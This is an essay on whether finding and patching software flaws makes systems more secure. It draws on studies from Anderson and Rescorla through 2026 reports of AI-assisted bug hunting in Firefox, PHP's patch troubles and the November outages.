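Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used this kind of arithmetic to compare an attacker with a defender. He supposed that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each of which would appear once in a billion hours on average. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal the British Army's list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

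Together, the million bugs cause one failure every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one bug in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the odds are 99 to 1 that he does not know about Paddy's. After ten years Brian has found about 95,000 bugs and Paddy has found ten, and the chance that Brian knows about any particular one of Paddy's is 9.5%. Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding a given bug.

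Anderson instead wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in the first year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's was among them, and would find Paddy's bug after ten years. Those first-year figures require 100 million hours of testing a year, ten times what Anderson had given Brian, and even then Brian would have only a 63% chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years. The error overstates Brian's chances, so it makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is.

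Brian has to know about every bug Paddy finds, while Paddy needs only one that Brian has missed. Even a far more thorough defender would be at a disadvantage. Someone with a 99% chance of finding each of 100 flaws has only a 37% chance of finding them all.

Anderson's argument depends heavily on there being a million bugs, however. If Windows had 10,000 bugs instead, each appearing once in 10 million hours, the program would fail exactly as often as before, and Paddy would still find about one bug in his first year. But Brian would find 63% of all the bugs in the first year, and after ten years he would probably have found every one. Anderson acknowledges that his argument requires enough different vulnerabilities "to do statistics". Finding out whether real software has that many rare flaws would require counting flaws over many years.

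Anderson also considers how a defender might escape. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to keep finding one security bug a year, or a grey market where he can trade what he knows. That is still a tiny effort compared with Brian's. A more promising possibility is that one change might remove many flaws at once. If half of the serious flaws were buffer overflows, for example, a new compiler could remove them. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, which is the idea behind the security kernel. Anderson did not expect companies like Microsoft to do this soon, because it would make life harder for application developers.

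Paddy's one bug also has to be enough to get him the list. USENIX's *Cost of Attack* describes an outside auditor's attack on a company, which began with a search for telephone numbers that modems answered. The auditor then got into the local networks through remote-control software on workstations and, with more work, learned the server passwords. Then the attack set off alarms, and the auditor had run out of time. The company clearly had flaws, but an attacker who needed to stay unnoticed would also have had to get past the alarms.

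### The price of breaking in

An attack like the auditor's takes work, special knowledge and time, and whoever commissioned it can find out how much. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) argues that a test should measure this as the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Cryptographers already judge codes this way, by estimating what it would cost to break one with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Real attackers have limited means, and a system that costs at least $1,000 to break may be good enough to protect $100 from a thief.

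Schechter would use rewards to measure the cost of breaking a system. If a company pays someone $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, then breaking that product costs at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price. For its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have collected the money. To avoid overpaying for easy flaws, it can start with a small reward and raise it over time. RSA, a cryptography company, had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys of its system.

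The second procedure adds a reward to penetrate-and-patch, which gives the company a sensible point at which to stop. It can stop when it believes that nobody can find the next flaw for less than the reward, even if flaws remain. The company is still inferring this from the fact that nobody has claimed the reward, and the inference holds only if capable people have heard of the offer, think they can win it, and have no better buyer. Schechter assumes that criminals will offer less than the company does. An intelligence service might offer more, and someone who already has a working attack doesn't need to spend anything more to find one.

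A failed test with a fixed budget supports a more modest claim about the average cost of breaking in, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Suppose that testers of a certain skill spend C dollars on average to find a way into a system, and that each further dollar spent is as likely to get them in as the last. The chance that they spend b dollars and find nothing is exp(−b/C), which is 5% when b is three times C. If the clinic spends $15,000 on testers who fail to get in, it can therefore be 95% confident that testers of similar skill would need more than $5,000 on average. Some would get in for less, and an attacker who knew something the testers did not might need only an afternoon. The estimate is still useful, and people who red-team language models sometimes report their results in a similar form, as the hours of skilled work that a jailbreak took.

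The clinic might reasonably stop there if it were sure that a thief could gain only its own letters and sell them for just a few hundred dollars. Schechter notes that his $1,000 system is no longer good enough if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts, and if 500 clinics run the same software, a $5,000 attack comes to $10 a clinic. The dollar figure also goes out of date, because tools get cheaper and knowledge spreads while the system stays the same. According to USENIX, an attacker with plenty of one resource needs less of the others, and the world contains enough resources to break any system.

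For a system that protects military secrets, a failed attack would be reassuring only if the testers had a far larger budget. A successful attack can settle the matter on a much smaller one. Karger and Schell broke Multics with part-time work that any foreign intelligence service could have afforded. The Air Force therefore did not need to know how many flaws remained to see that Multics was too cheap to break.

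## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Unlike the Air Force with Multics, a company that keeps finding and fixing flaws in its own product needs to know at least roughly how many are left, because fixing them can make the product secure only if flaws eventually become scarce. Schell's third premise, that new attackers find new flaws, implies that flaws stay plentiful. Later researchers could test this premise on public records of flaws.

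### The dispute of 2004 to 2006

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that searching for flaws might be making no noticeable difference. If a release of a program starts with a fixed stock of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer as the release ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of published flaws. He counted the discoveries in each quarter after release for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. He found no significant trend in any of them.

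He then took 1,391 flaws from a few dozen programs and grouped them by the year they entered the software. Among the groups for 1997 to 2000, the rate of discovery clearly fell only for 1999. It also fell when he pooled all the flaws, but pooling exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw when he collected the data. Even if the pooled decline were accurate, half of the flaws would survive about two and a half years of searching.

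Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying the rate was constant. The quarterly counts of flaws fell in three of his four operating systems, but the declines were only about one and a half times the standard error, and statisticians usually require two. The declines could be due to chance, or they could be real but impossible to establish from so few flaws.

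Rescorla argued that if flaws hardly run out, publishing a fix may do more harm than good. A published fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who is slow to install the fix. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw, C_pub the damage that follows publication, and C_priv the extra damage an attacker could do in secret beforehand. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if p(C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. If p is 10%, the secret damage has to be more than nine times the public damage. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero and publishing does not reduce the expected damage. Rescorla noted that the calculation would be different for a company that could repair a flaw without revealing it.

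He acknowledged that the data were poor. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment explained that ICAT's dates could be wrong by months and that people who reported a flaw often tested only the current version of a program, which made old flaws seem newer than they were. He also noted that the statistical models assume that the program changes only through repairs and that time is measured by testing effort, so that a month in which nobody looked isn't counted as evidence that no flaws remained.

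A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They merged five lists of flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 flaws they identified, 87 were already in the code when the study period began.

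Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, since the 95% ranges for the two halves, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and in the only one that fitted well, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the beginning to 42 at the end. They also used that model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

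So flaws can become scarcer, though slowly. Half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, much as one would expect from the debugging limit. Ozment and Schechter also deliberately chose a favourable case, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. A decline in OpenBSD is therefore weak evidence about those other projects. They counted closely related flaws as one, which may have made the decline look steeper. While the original flaws were becoming rarer, new code introduced 53 of the 140 flaws in the study.

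They also had no measure of how hard people were looking. In 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling count might therefore mean fewer flaws, or just fewer people working on them.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD count to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next, although newly written code was not reliably safer than older code. Shi and colleagues warn that the latest releases may look better than they are, because flaws can't be counted until someone finds them. Half of the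 Firefox flaws had lasted more than 308 days before a fix, and a tenth had lasted more than four years.

### When two people find the same flaw

A critic on a mailing list told Rescorla that, in his experience, the bugs he himself found were ones other people were likely to find too. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that had not been studied enough. The question matters because the overlap between the flaws two searchers find can be used to estimate how many flaws there are.

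Suppose two testers search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 flaws are on both lists, the first tester apparently found half of all the flaws, so the total is about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only five are on both lists, the same calculation gives 2,000.

A small overlap also supports the critics of penetrate-and-patch more directly. If the second tester is an attacker who finds 100 flaws, and only five of them are on the defender's list, the defender can fix everything on that list and the attacker still has 95 flaws to use. But a small overlap also means that an attacker is unlikely to find any one particular flaw that somebody leaves unrepaired. Governments that keep flaws secret for their own spying depend on other attackers not finding them.

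Ozment made an early estimate of the rediscovery rate by counting how often Microsoft, in its security bulletins, thanked more than one finder for the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the records of several projects and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) did the same in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* for thousands of reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome.

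| Study | Software | Flaws that more than one party reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, public releases, 2008–2022 | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, public releases, 2012–2022 | 9.3% |

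The two Firefox figures differ partly because Herr and colleagues counted only serious flaws. They also cite a RAND Corporation study of a small private collection of flaws, which found that outsiders rediscovered 5.76% of them in a year.

Putting these percentages straight into the formula would be a mistake. Once a flaw is public, hardly anyone has a reason to report it again, so the records include only rediscoveries made in the weeks before the fix comes out. That makes the overlap look too small and the stock of flaws too large. Searchers also influence one another, which biases the estimates the other way. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the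 original report. Finally, Chromium's 8.6% is the share of flaws that anyone found again, and because 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in its public releases, the overlap between any two of them would be much smaller.

The rediscovery rates clearly rule out Rescorla's extreme case, in which the supply of flaws is endless and nobody ever finds the same one twice. But the rates are still far too low for defenders to assume they have already fixed most of the flaws a determined attacker knows about.

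Atefi and colleagues are more optimistic. They infer that finding and fixing flaws has made the remaining ones harder to find, because public releases of both browsers attract many more outside searchers than test versions do without a matching rise in the rediscovery rate. They also report that company staff, outside searchers and real attackers tended to find different types of flaw, which is evidence for Schell's third premise.

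### Firefox in 2026

In 2026 Mozilla used a new kind of searcher to look for flaws in Firefox, which good teams had already attacked for years. None of the 1970s evaluations had done this. Mozilla had an internal team attacking Firefox and rewarded outsiders who found flaws. Its developers also relied heavily on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of junk input to see whether it crashes. Through 2025 they fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

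From February 2026, the AI company Anthropic worked with Mozilla to search Firefox's code with language models. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, and an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of flaws fixed each month rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, then to 423 in April. The April total consists of those 271 flaws, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of the 111 also came from Mythos Preview, but Mozilla fixed them in other releases.

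Many copies of a model worked in parallel, each on one file of source code. Each copy was told that its file contained a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test to demonstrate it. The model could run its own tests and drop any suspected bug it failed to reproduce. Earlier attempts with older models had produced too many false alarms to be worth the engineers' time.

Mozilla credits the increase from 22 flaws to 271 to both better models and better technique. The published figures don't separate the two effects, so the counts are not a direct comparison of the models. Between the two searches, Mozilla built and tuned its own system for running models on Firefox, and it used that system to find further flaws with Opus 4.6.

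Not all of the 271 flaws gave an attacker a way to take over someone's computer. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It gives this rating when a crash looks dangerous, usually without building an attack to check. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a confined process with few privileges, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to escape it. The second premise, that an attacker needs only one flaw, therefore fits Firefox rather badly.

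The age of some flaws is better evidence about the supply. Mozilla published a small and, by its own account, somewhat arbitrary sample of the bug reports. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. Triggering a third required a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number in the browser, and fuzzers had missed it for years. The 20-year-old flaw must have been in every release that Shi and colleagues studied, yet it could not appear in their totals. The decline they measured was real for the flaws that people could find at the time, but other flaws remained.

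Mozilla nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion to Schell's. "The defects are finite," it wrote in April, and defenders could at last hope to find them all. It argues that attackers had an advantage because automatic tools could not find some flaws that a skilled person could, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one. Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that better models won't uncover entirely new kinds of flaws. If machines can cheaply find everything that people can, attackers no longer gain an advantage from months of searching.

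This is a serious argument, but it is about kinds of flaw, and a model that can find every kind may still miss many examples of each, as people did for 20 years. There was never really any doubt that a program nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. In Ross Anderson's example, Paddy had the advantage over Brian even though Windows had only a million bugs. Two weeks later Mozilla wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox," and said it was still searching mainly in selected parts of the code.

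Before the search, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's privileged process. Instead of repairing these escapes one at a time, Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could modify the objects by default. This removed an unknown number of flaws at once, including ones that nobody had found. Encouragingly, the logs of the 2026 search show that the models tried this route repeatedly without success.

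### The counts after April

If the April campaign had removed most of the flaws, later counts should be low. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 167 flaws for the release of 27 October, 108 of them high severity. That is fewer than in April, but Firefox had moved to a faster release cycle in September, and the previous version had come out only two weeks before. At 167 a fortnight, Mozilla would be fixing about 360 flaws a month. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) gives a count of 76 at the end of September, which would be about 165 a month at the same two-week pace. Even the lower monthly figure is more than five times the usual number in 2025.

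New searchers were also still finding new flaws. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, with finding at least six high-impact flaws. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws. By then Mozilla had been searching the browser with strong models for about nine months.

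Other software had a similar year. According to a count by the news site The Register, cited in Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. Security NEXT lists a Chrome update with 52 fixes and a macOS update with nearly 300, both released at about the same time as Firefox 159. Hendrix and Faler also mention a run of outages in November that suggested hurried fixes were breaking things.

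Part of this rise comes from how flaws are counted. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, which are public identifiers for disclosed flaws, but companies assign them differently. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. It has since begun to give each such bug its own. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies need not assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. Judged only by CVE counts, Firefox would appear to get worse between April and October, although the number of bugs per release had probably fallen.

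Hendrix and Faler quote a Register headline saying that Linus Torvalds, who created and still oversees the Linux kernel, saw signs in early November that the surge in AI-prompted fixes had peaked. They write that a few days later a newspaper reported that Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within months. Both forecasts could be right, because Torvalds was talking about the fixes that reach one project, and Clinton about what better models would find in everything else, including critical infrastructure that people are slow to repair.

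### Three explanations for a rising count

A sudden rise in fixes can mean that the program contains many flaws, that someone has started searching with a better tool, or that programmers are adding faulty code faster than before. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and each leads to different expectations about what happens next.

Suppose searchers find a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month. All three programs in the table have about 400 fixes in April, as Firefox did, but differ in how many flaws they start with and how many new ones arrive.

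| Program | Flaws at the start | Share found each month | New flaws each month | Fixes in April | Fixes in May | Fixes in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool, better searcher | 1,000 | 40% | 20 | 400 | 248 | 38 |
| Deep pool, better searcher | 10,000 | 4% | 20 | 400 | 385 | 317 |
| Small pool, much more faulty code | 1,000 | 40% | 300 | 400 | 360 | 305 |

The number of fixes falls after April in all three programs, so a peak like the one Torvalds described is no evidence that the flaws are running out. We would expect a peak after any sudden improvement in searching, and one could also occur because maintainers were too exhausted to handle more. How far and how soon the count falls is more informative.

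Firefox's autumn figures seem too high for a small pool of flaws that one better searcher had mostly emptied. But there were several better searchers between April and October, and Mozilla may also have extended its search to more of the code, either of which would have kept the count up. The count alone is also practically useless for telling a deep pool from a steady stream of new flaws, since the October figures for those two programs are 317 and 305.

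Knowing when each flaw entered the code would separate them. Ozment and Schechter worked this out by hand for 140 flaws, and someone could do the same for the 423 that Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla's sample includes old flaws, so new code is unlikely to explain much of the jump in Firefox fixes. If it did, programmers would have had to become about fifteen times as careless, or as productive, within a few months. Nobody can draw the same conclusion about the 100,000 flaws worldwide, because that total covers both old and new programs.

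Mozilla could test whether the supply of flaws is small by fixing what the model found the first time, then running the same model again on the same code with the same budget. If the supply were small, the second list would be much shorter. Keeping the effort constant removes a problem that has troubled every study since Rescorla's, though the test measures only the flaws this model can find.

Comparing the flaws that two models find would help with that limitation. Suppose that OpenAI's model searched the version of Firefox from just before the April fixes and found 200 flaws. If 150 of them were among the 271 that Mythos Preview had found, the estimated total would be about 360, and the two models together would already have found most of them. If only 20 were among the 271, the estimate would be about 2,700. The 81 flaws that OpenAI reported can't be used for this comparison, because they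 exclude any that its model found but Mozilla had already fixed. The trial would have to use a model that had not learned of the April fixes in training, and the estimate would be too low if the two models searched in similar ways.

Without such figures, the evidence supports Schell's third premise for the period he wrote about and most of the time since. New searchers kept finding new flaws, even in one of the most thoroughly searched programs. But the evidence does not show that they always will. OpenBSD's old flaws became scarcer under the scrutiny they received then, and Firefox's could too after a few more years of cheap, thorough searching.

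Whether the total then stays low depends on how many new flaws programmers add. In the table's calculation, the total eventually settles at the level where each month's discoveries equal that month's new flaws. If searchers find 40% of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 50 when programmers add 20 a month and at 750 when they add 300, which would always leave an attacker plenty to find.

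Mozilla acknowledges this danger in a footnote to its claim that the defects are finite. It expects to find them all because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that others could reason about whether each part was correct. As AI writes more of the code, it may become too complicated for anyone to understand, and its flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla calls it essential that people can still understand such software. It also plans to have its models examine each change as it goes into the code, so that only the flaws they miss would be added.

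## When the fix is faulty, partial or never installed

Repairs change the code, so some of the flaws that programmers add come from fixing old ones. Schell based his fourth premise, that fixes are faulty, on a few good anecdotes, such as Honeywell's correction of Multics, rather than on a count of how often repairs go wrong.

Fixes can also fail without adding any new error. A fix may stop the reported attack but leave its cause in place. Even a perfect fix does not protect a computer until someone installs it, as with the pointer flaw on the Multics machine at Rome.

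### How often a security fix goes wrong

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, measured the rate in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and every change to it. They started with the 80,741 published flaws in a US government database and followed its links to the changes that fixed them. This gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 flaws in 682 projects, ranging from a 103-line news plug-in to the 20-million-line Linux kernel.

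To find faulty fixes, Li and Paxson searched each project's records for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the original fix. About 22% of the flaws had more than one change. In roughly a third of those cases, all the changes came within a day, and Li and Paxson assumed that the developers had split one repair into pieces. They read 50 of the other 440 cases by hand. In 26, the first fix had not fully fixed the flaw, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. Scaled up to the whole collection, these counts imply that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors.

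Because Li and Paxson read only 50 cases, chance alone could put the true rates anywhere from about 5% to 9% and from 3% to 7%. A bigger problem is that their search missed later repairs whose authors didn't mention the first one, and faulty fixes nobody had noticed yet, so they warn that their rates are probably too low. They cite earlier studies of bug fixes in general, which found problems with 9% of fixes in three Java projects and 15% to 25% in several versions of Linux.

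Even at the highest of these failure rates, repairs would reduce the number of flaws. Programmers starting with 100 flaws would need about 114 repairs to remove them all if 7% of repairs left the flaw in place and 5% added a new one, and 133 if a quarter of repairs failed. Repairs would have to fail about eight times as often as Li and Paxson found before the number of flaws stopped falling. This calculation likely overstates the repairs needed, since it counts every new error as a security flaw, and many were probably ordinary bugs. An average over 682 projects could also hide a few programs as tangled as GCOS, in which repairs did far worse. But the strong version of the fourth premise, that repairs add flaws as fast as they remove them, looks false as a general claim about software.

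The time it took to correct faulty fixes is more worrying. A typical harmful fix lasted about a month before someone corrected it, but a typical incomplete fix lasted six months, during which everyone who had installed it had reason to think they were safe. This difference is to be expected, because users complain when an update breaks something and hardly anyone notices a hole that is still partly open.

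### Attacks on flaws already patched

Attackers look for holes that a fix has left partly open. Google's Project Zero team studies zero-day attacks that defenders catch in real use, and its review *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reported that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already made public. WeLiveSecurity (2021) puts the count at six out of 24 and quotes Stone as saying that for some of them the attackers had to change only a line or two of code. One flaw in Internet Explorer was a variant of three earlier flaws, all of which attackers had already used.

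Stone (2022) counted 18 such attacks in the first half of 2022, and at least nine of them used variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. The figure for the whole year was 17 out of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. The rise from a quarter to about two fifths could easily be chance, because the numbers are so small.

These are shares of attacks, so they don't mean that two patches in five fail. If only about 7% of fixes are incomplete, attackers seem to favour the flaws that incomplete fixes leave behind, presumably because someone has already shown them where to look. The comparison is loose because Li and Paxson studied open-source projects, while Stone counts attacks on all kinds of products, including closed-source ones. Defenders may also recognise an attack more easily when it resembles an old one, which would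 make variants look more common than they are.

Stone argues that more thorough patching could have prevented at least half of the attacks in early 2022. It could have prevented those particular attacks, but the attackers might have bought or found another flaw. They would at least have had to spend money or effort to get it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two flaws that PHP's developers patched in October 2026 show how hard it can be to fix an underlying cause. PHP is a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was preparing a piece of internal data, PHP could stop, leave the data unfinished, and later treat it as complete. An attacker who arranged this carefully could take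 over the server.

The history comes from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing another issue that outside auditors had reported. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

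Like Schell, the PHP team knew that a repair can go wrong. It was afraid of shipping the wrong fix and went two years without shipping any.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm, reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. Krebs on Security quotes researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company that also reported the problem, as saying that the attack was at the edge of what people could manage and that AI models had made it much easier. The code was no worse than it had been in 2024. The team had given the problem less priority partly because nobody knew how to exploit it, and that reason no longer applied once attackers became more capable.

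The patches, released on 21 October, also fixed a related flaw in which a fatal error could leave PHP referring to memory that belonged to an earlier request. Four weeks later, another PHP release corrected 17 flaws, seven of them critical. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the seven was an incomplete fix for the October flaws.

*phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) describes another flaw in that release. PHP keeps a small session file for each visitor so that a site can remember who has logged in. Even with the October patches, if a memory or time limit stopped PHP while it was writing this file, the file could be left half-written, and the next request would read it as though it were complete.

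In all three flaws, something interrupts PHP, unfinished or outdated data stays behind, and PHP later relies on it. The October patches fixed two cases in memory, and the session file was a third case, on disk. To remove the cause, programmers would have to check every point at which PHP can stop halfway and make sure it never uses anything it has not finished, which would take a long time in a program of PHP's size. Attackers were already trying to exploit the October flaws before the patches came out, so a partial fix in October was clearly better than a complete one in December.

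### What attackers learn from a patch

As Rescorla pointed out, a published fix reveals the flaw. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019) warn in *Detecting "0-Day" Vulnerability* that in open-source software it also exposes the vulnerable code. Anyone can compare the code before and after the patch, and doing so is rarely difficult. In Li and Paxson's collection, the median security fix changed seven lines, and 59% changed only one function, a named block of code that does one job.

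Open-source projects also often give attackers a head start. Developers put a fix into the public code as soon as they write it, but users usually get it only with the next release. For more than half of the flaws Li and Paxson studied, the fix had been public for over a week before anyone announced the flaw. Another 21% had no fix when they were announced, and a quarter of those still had none a month later.

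PHP's maintainers tried to avoid this by giving the October patches to the largest web hosts in secret before publishing them. The flaws' identifiers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and some attackers knew of the flaws even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the release.

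The wave of hacked websites that many people expected did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives most of the credit to the early patches for large hosts, but adds that the flaws were hard to exploit and that "we got lucky". Both explanations are plausible, and one episode isn't enough to show how much each contributed. This matters for the next flaw of this kind because PHP can provide early patches again but can't count on being lucky.

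### The outages of November 2026

Attackers study patches, so defenders want to install them quickly, which leaves less time for testing. Many people suspected that rushed patches were to blame when several large American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the failures: Microsoft's email went down for millions of users, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, customers of the bank Chase had trouble accessing their money, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified network, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay services failed.

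None of the companies or agencies called its failure an attack. Most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites, and administration officials said the outages were not connected. An upgrade may have nothing to do with security, so these statements don't establish that security patches caused the outages.

The link to security patches comes from other people. Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. The evidence for this link is therefore fairly good for the NSA and the banks, because a senator's office has confirmed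 it openly, but much weaker for Microsoft, the FAA and Apple.

The two accounts could both be true, since a security patch that crashes a bank's computers is also an upgrade that went wrong. The outages could also have a common cause without sharing a technical fault. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, and Bank of America had 3,000 staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. If each patch has the same small chance of breaking something, eight times as many patches will cause about eight times as many failures, even if everyone is just as careful. Nobody can tell whether haste made things worse unless each organisation says which change failed and whether it skipped any of the usual tests.

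Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He still thinks updating is necessary, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison is reasonable. An outage doesn't let anyone read or change what they shouldn't, so the November failures don't support Schell's claim that repairs create new ways in. But Li and Paxson point out that a bad experience with one update can make people put off the next. A bank that delays its patches after an outage leaves known flaws open for longer.

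### Who gets a good fix in time

Software companies have developed remedies for each of these problems. With automatic updates, a program installs its own fixes, so nobody has to remember to. In a staged release, the vendor sends a new version to a small share of users first and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. A regression test checks after every later change that an old failure has not come back. A company that makes a web browser can use all three, because it controls both the program and the means of updating it.

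Automatic updates spread a faulty fix as quickly as a good one, so vendors combine them with staged release. But staging delays the fix for most users. If a vendor sends a patch to 1% of users on Monday and to everyone else on Wednesday, attackers have two days to study it while 99% of users remain exposed. The early patches for PHP's large hosts were a form of staged release that kept attackers from studying the fix for as long as everyone kept the secret.

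Regression tests catch old flaws that return, but not variants of them. Stone (2022) traces a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that programmers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. A test that repeated the original failure could have caught it in 2016. But in the clinic's program, a test that typed 1042 into the address bar would have passed while the print button still gave users other people's letters.

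Large organisations with many connected systems benefit less from these remedies. A bank cannot let every supplier update the bank's computers overnight, because a supplier's tests don't cover the bank's own combination of programs. Fixes can also take a long time to reach phones. According to Security Affairs, Android patches in 2022 took so long to arrive that attackers could use publicly known flaws as if they were new.

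Small open-source projects have trouble producing fixes. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, says PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. This omits the developers the PHP Foundation pays, several of whom worked around the clock on the October flaws. But Whittaker reports that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. The foundation says its security team has worked through more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still works on every patch.

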